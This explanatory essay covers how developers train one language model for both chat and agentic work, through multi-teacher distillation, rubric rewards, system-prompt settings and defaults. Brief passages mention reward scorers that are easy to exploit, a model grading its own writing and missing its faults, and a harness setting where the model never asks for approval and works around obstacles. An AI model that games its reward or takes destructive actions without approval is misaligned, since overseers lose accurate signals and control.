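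The Chinese company Z.ai trained one model for both uses, *GLM-4.5* (2025). It first used supervised fine-tuning to teach its pretrained model the basics of chat, reasoning and tool use. It then used reinforcement learning to produce three expert models, one for reasoning, one for agentic work and one for general chat. Z.ai collected millions of examples from these experts, including stories, translations, small talk, maths and software projects. Finally, it fine-tuned the pretrained model on the whole collection. The resulting model could reason before replying or reply directly.

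In this method the student trains only on its teachers' text, so it sees no examples of how to recover from a mistake that no teacher would have made. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write its own attempts, which a teacher then corrects token by token.

DeepSeek changed to this method between two versions. It trained specialists for DeepSeek-V4 much as it had for V3.2, each with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO on its own subject. V3.2 had then gone through reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. Training minimises

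*w*₁ · D(student, teacher 1) + *w*₂ · D(student, teacher 2) + …

where each *w* is the importance DeepSeek gives to a teacher, and D measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from that teacher's. D is the average, over the tokens the student might write, of log(student's probability / teacher's probability).

Suppose someone asks about freezing rice, and the student is equally likely to begin with a heading or with a plain sentence. The chat teacher would use a heading only 5% of the time. Then

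D = 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.05) + 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.95) ≈ 0.83

If training cuts the student's headings to 10%, D falls to about 0.02. The feedback applies directly to the choice of a heading, whereas basic outcome-based training would give a needless heading in a correct answer the same credit as everything else.

This could make the student's writing much more readable, since a teacher that writes well can correct a clumsy sentence even when the answer is right. But the chat teacher mainly corrects chat responses, while the coding specialist teaches the student on coding tasks. If that specialist writes its final reports in shorthand, the student will learn to do so too.

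Z.ai trained its next generation, described in *GLM-5* (2026), first on reasoning, then on agentic work, and then on general conversation. Z.ai acknowledges that training for one goal after another can gradually degrade what the model learned earlier. To counter this, it adds a last round of on-policy distillation, in which copies of the model saved at the end of earlier stages act as teachers. The description of this step doesn't include figures for how much the model had lost or recovered.

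Developers disagree about how many specialists they need and where chat belongs. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, including one for coding and one for office work. *InfiX-V1* (2026) has three, two of them for agentic work. The third covers chat, writing, maths, science and code generation, so these skills could interfere with each other even before the specialists are merged. Reflection's Beam has two specialists.

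### What the merger loses

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the problem as a "see-saw", in which improving one skill makes others worse. It too addresses this with on-policy distillation from several teachers. *MOPD* (2026) reports that the finished MiMo model matched or beat the relevant teacher on most benchmarks, so specialists can be combined without losing much performance.

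This method can fail badly if the teachers don't suit the student. In a smaller experiment, the same study replaced the maths teacher with a stronger model that wrote differently from the student. With one of the two training formulas, the student's scores on two maths tests fell from about 52 and 65 to below 1, while its scores in other subjects changed by less than five points. A developer whose agents write poorly may not be able to fix them by using a model from another family that writes better as the teacher.

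*Open-MOPD* (2026) merged three specialists and traced most of the loss in performance to how training divided its effort among them. One cause was that some subjects produce far more tokens than others. If a typical attempt at a coding task has 20,000 tokens and a chat reply has 400, a developer who trains on equal numbers of each could believe the two uses are balanced, even though chat supplies only 2% of the tokens. The other two causes were that some specialists' corrections were larger than others', and that training reused corrections after the merged model had changed. Fixing all three reduced the gap between the merged model and its specialists from 3.50 points to 0.31.

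Teachers still interfere with each other when the training is divided fairly between them. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found, in student models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that a teacher affects skills outside its own subject, so sending maths prompts only to the maths teacher doesn't stop the other teachers from changing the student's maths. As one teacher's share of the training grows, the student's score on every benchmark moves towards that teacher's score. An agentic specialist that converses badly could therefore make the student worse at conversation even if it never grades a chat reply, although the experiments didn't test this.

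Small student models may have less capacity to combine several specialists' skills. *P²-MOPD* (2026) first merged the specialists' weights by simple arithmetic, which gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model 44% of the medical specialist's advantage. Ordinary distillation then lowered the model's medical score in all three runs. The paper's own method, which also adjusts how much each specialist's weights contribute during training, prevented the drop.

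Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* still contains the clearest report of a loss in conversation. Its combined model came from the same kind of distillation and needed stronger cues to behave conversationally. Distillation seems to reduce interference well in subjects with scores, but there is much less evidence about conversational manner. It also makes allocation explicit, because someone has to choose the weight *w* for chat. It can't resolve conflicting ideals by itself, since the student still has to tell from the context which teacher to imitate.

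### Scoring writing without a test suite

A chat specialist needs its own reward, and a test suite can't check a condolence letter. One solution is a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular task. For the letter, a developer might ask whether it names the person who died, avoids stock phrases, offers no advice and stays under 150 words. A model then judges the letter against the list. If the letter meets three of the four criteria, it might earn 0.75 points.

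DeepSeek-V4 uses rubrics for tasks that are hard to check, instead of the usual reward model that only produces a score. The same network writes and grades the replies, and DeepSeek trains it to do both at the same time. It reasons about each reply before grading it. DeepSeek says this gives reliable scores with few human annotations.

Having a model grade its own writing makes it cheaper to train for conversation, which should ease the allocation problem. But the model may miss its own faults. If it rates an obscure phrase like "seam-shaped" as clear, it probably won't mark the phrase down unless the rubric covers readability for outsiders.

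To guard against this, Z.ai trained GLM-5 partly on answers by skilled people, as examples of good style. It had found that the replies of models trained only on model-written text drift towards a recognisable style that is often verbose and formulaic. It also mixed three kinds of reward: fixed rules, which are precise but cover little; trained scorers, which are efficient but easy to exploit; and judges that reason, which are harder to exploit but less consistent. Neither company reports a comparison that isolates how these choices affect people's enjoyment of the model.

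### Settings and instructions

The cheapest approach is to train one model and give customers controls to adjust it. Some of these controls rely on behaviour learned in training. For example, DeepSeek trained specialist models for DeepSeek-V4's three levels of effort, using different length penalties and context limits. The highest level also adds an instruction to be extremely thorough.

Other controls are written instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as efficient and task-oriented by default and tells companies that build conversational products to add warmth themselves. It separates personality, which is how the model sounds, from collaboration style, which covers when the model asks questions or makes assumptions. One sample personality includes the line "Conversation should feel easy and alive, but not chatty for its own sake." For GPT-6.2, which sometimes waits for confirmation, OpenAI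 instead offers an instruction that favors autonomous work, "Bias towards action, and persist until you've completed the task".

Anthropic publishes two opposing instructions for Claude side by side. One tells it to make changes by default and infer what the user probably wants, while the other tells it to give information and recommendations unless the user clearly asks for changes. Anthropic also warns that if someone asks "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes suggest them without making them.

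The *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) gives contradictory advice for different products. For ambiguous questions, it generally recommends that the model ask up to three precise questions or set out two or three interpretations. For a web research agent, it recommends that the model never ask and instead cover every plausible meaning at length. Both instructions are sensible, which is good evidence that some of the trade-off is a conflict between ideals, and that a few sentences in the prompt can often settle which ideal applies.

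A harness can also tell the model directly whether anyone is available. In OpenAI's standard instructions for GPT-5-Codex, the model must never ask for approval under one setting and must work around obstacles instead. Under another, it must ask before running a destructive command that the user didn't request. The same weights can therefore serve programmers whether or not they are watching.

Instructions don't always work, and users disagree about how well they work. In August 2026, The Daily Claude (2026), a newsletter that summarises Reddit discussions, reported that Opus 5's prose was the main complaint in two forums for Claude users. Anthropic had just added a "Concise" style to Claude Code, which puts the result first and drops the preamble. Several commenters doubted that output styles would solve the problem. One developer had already tried other styles and custom instructions, and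 had paused some side projects rather than read the model's output. The popular workarounds were to go back to an older model or ask for a plainer explanation. These are anecdotes, but they fit the idea that instructions can change the length of a model's writing more easily than its style.

Long instructions can also cause problems. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the old rules had contradicted users' requests or one another. One rule was to write no comments in code by default, which guarded against older models' bad comments but was wrong for complicated programs. Anthropic replaced it with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

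The figure overstates how much guidance the models can do without, because Anthropic moved some of it elsewhere. Instructions for reviewing code, for example, now load only when they're needed. The result also covers only coding evaluations, not how readable Claude's messages to the user are. Anthropic's internal tests missed the harm from its length limits in April, so a good result on one set of tests isn't conclusive. Still, the result suggests that newer models can infer more from context, which a single model must do to serve both uses.

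### Who pays when the default is wrong?

A company that builds on a model can correct a bad default once for all its customers. If GPT-5.5 is too brisk for a bereavement charity's helpline, the charity's developer can write a short paragraph about tone and test it in an afternoon. Programmers who use agents often know how to write such instructions too, and they have a good reason to do so when a job stalls overnight.

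Chat users seldom write instructions, and each may lose only a few seconds to a needless search or an extra paragraph. But if overlong replies wasted ten seconds a week for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the total would be about 3.3 million hours a week. Individual users lose too little to complain, and coding benchmarks don't measure the loss.

A company that chose its defaults by benchmark scores would make its model more autonomous than users may want. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* offers a system prompt that the company tuned on internal tests, partly for "bias for action". The guide advises developers to increase the model's autonomy further when they run evaluations, but notes that "in actual usage more clarification may be desirable".

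There is a good argument for giving the model defaults that suit chat. An agent nearly always runs in a harness, whose developer can add an instruction to persist, while someone who types a question into a model with no system prompt supplies only the question. The argument is weaker for ChatGPT and the Claude app, because there the company writes the system prompt and can use it to change the defaults. If chat users still get a brisk agent, either instructions can't fix the problem or the company hasn't made the effort to fix it.
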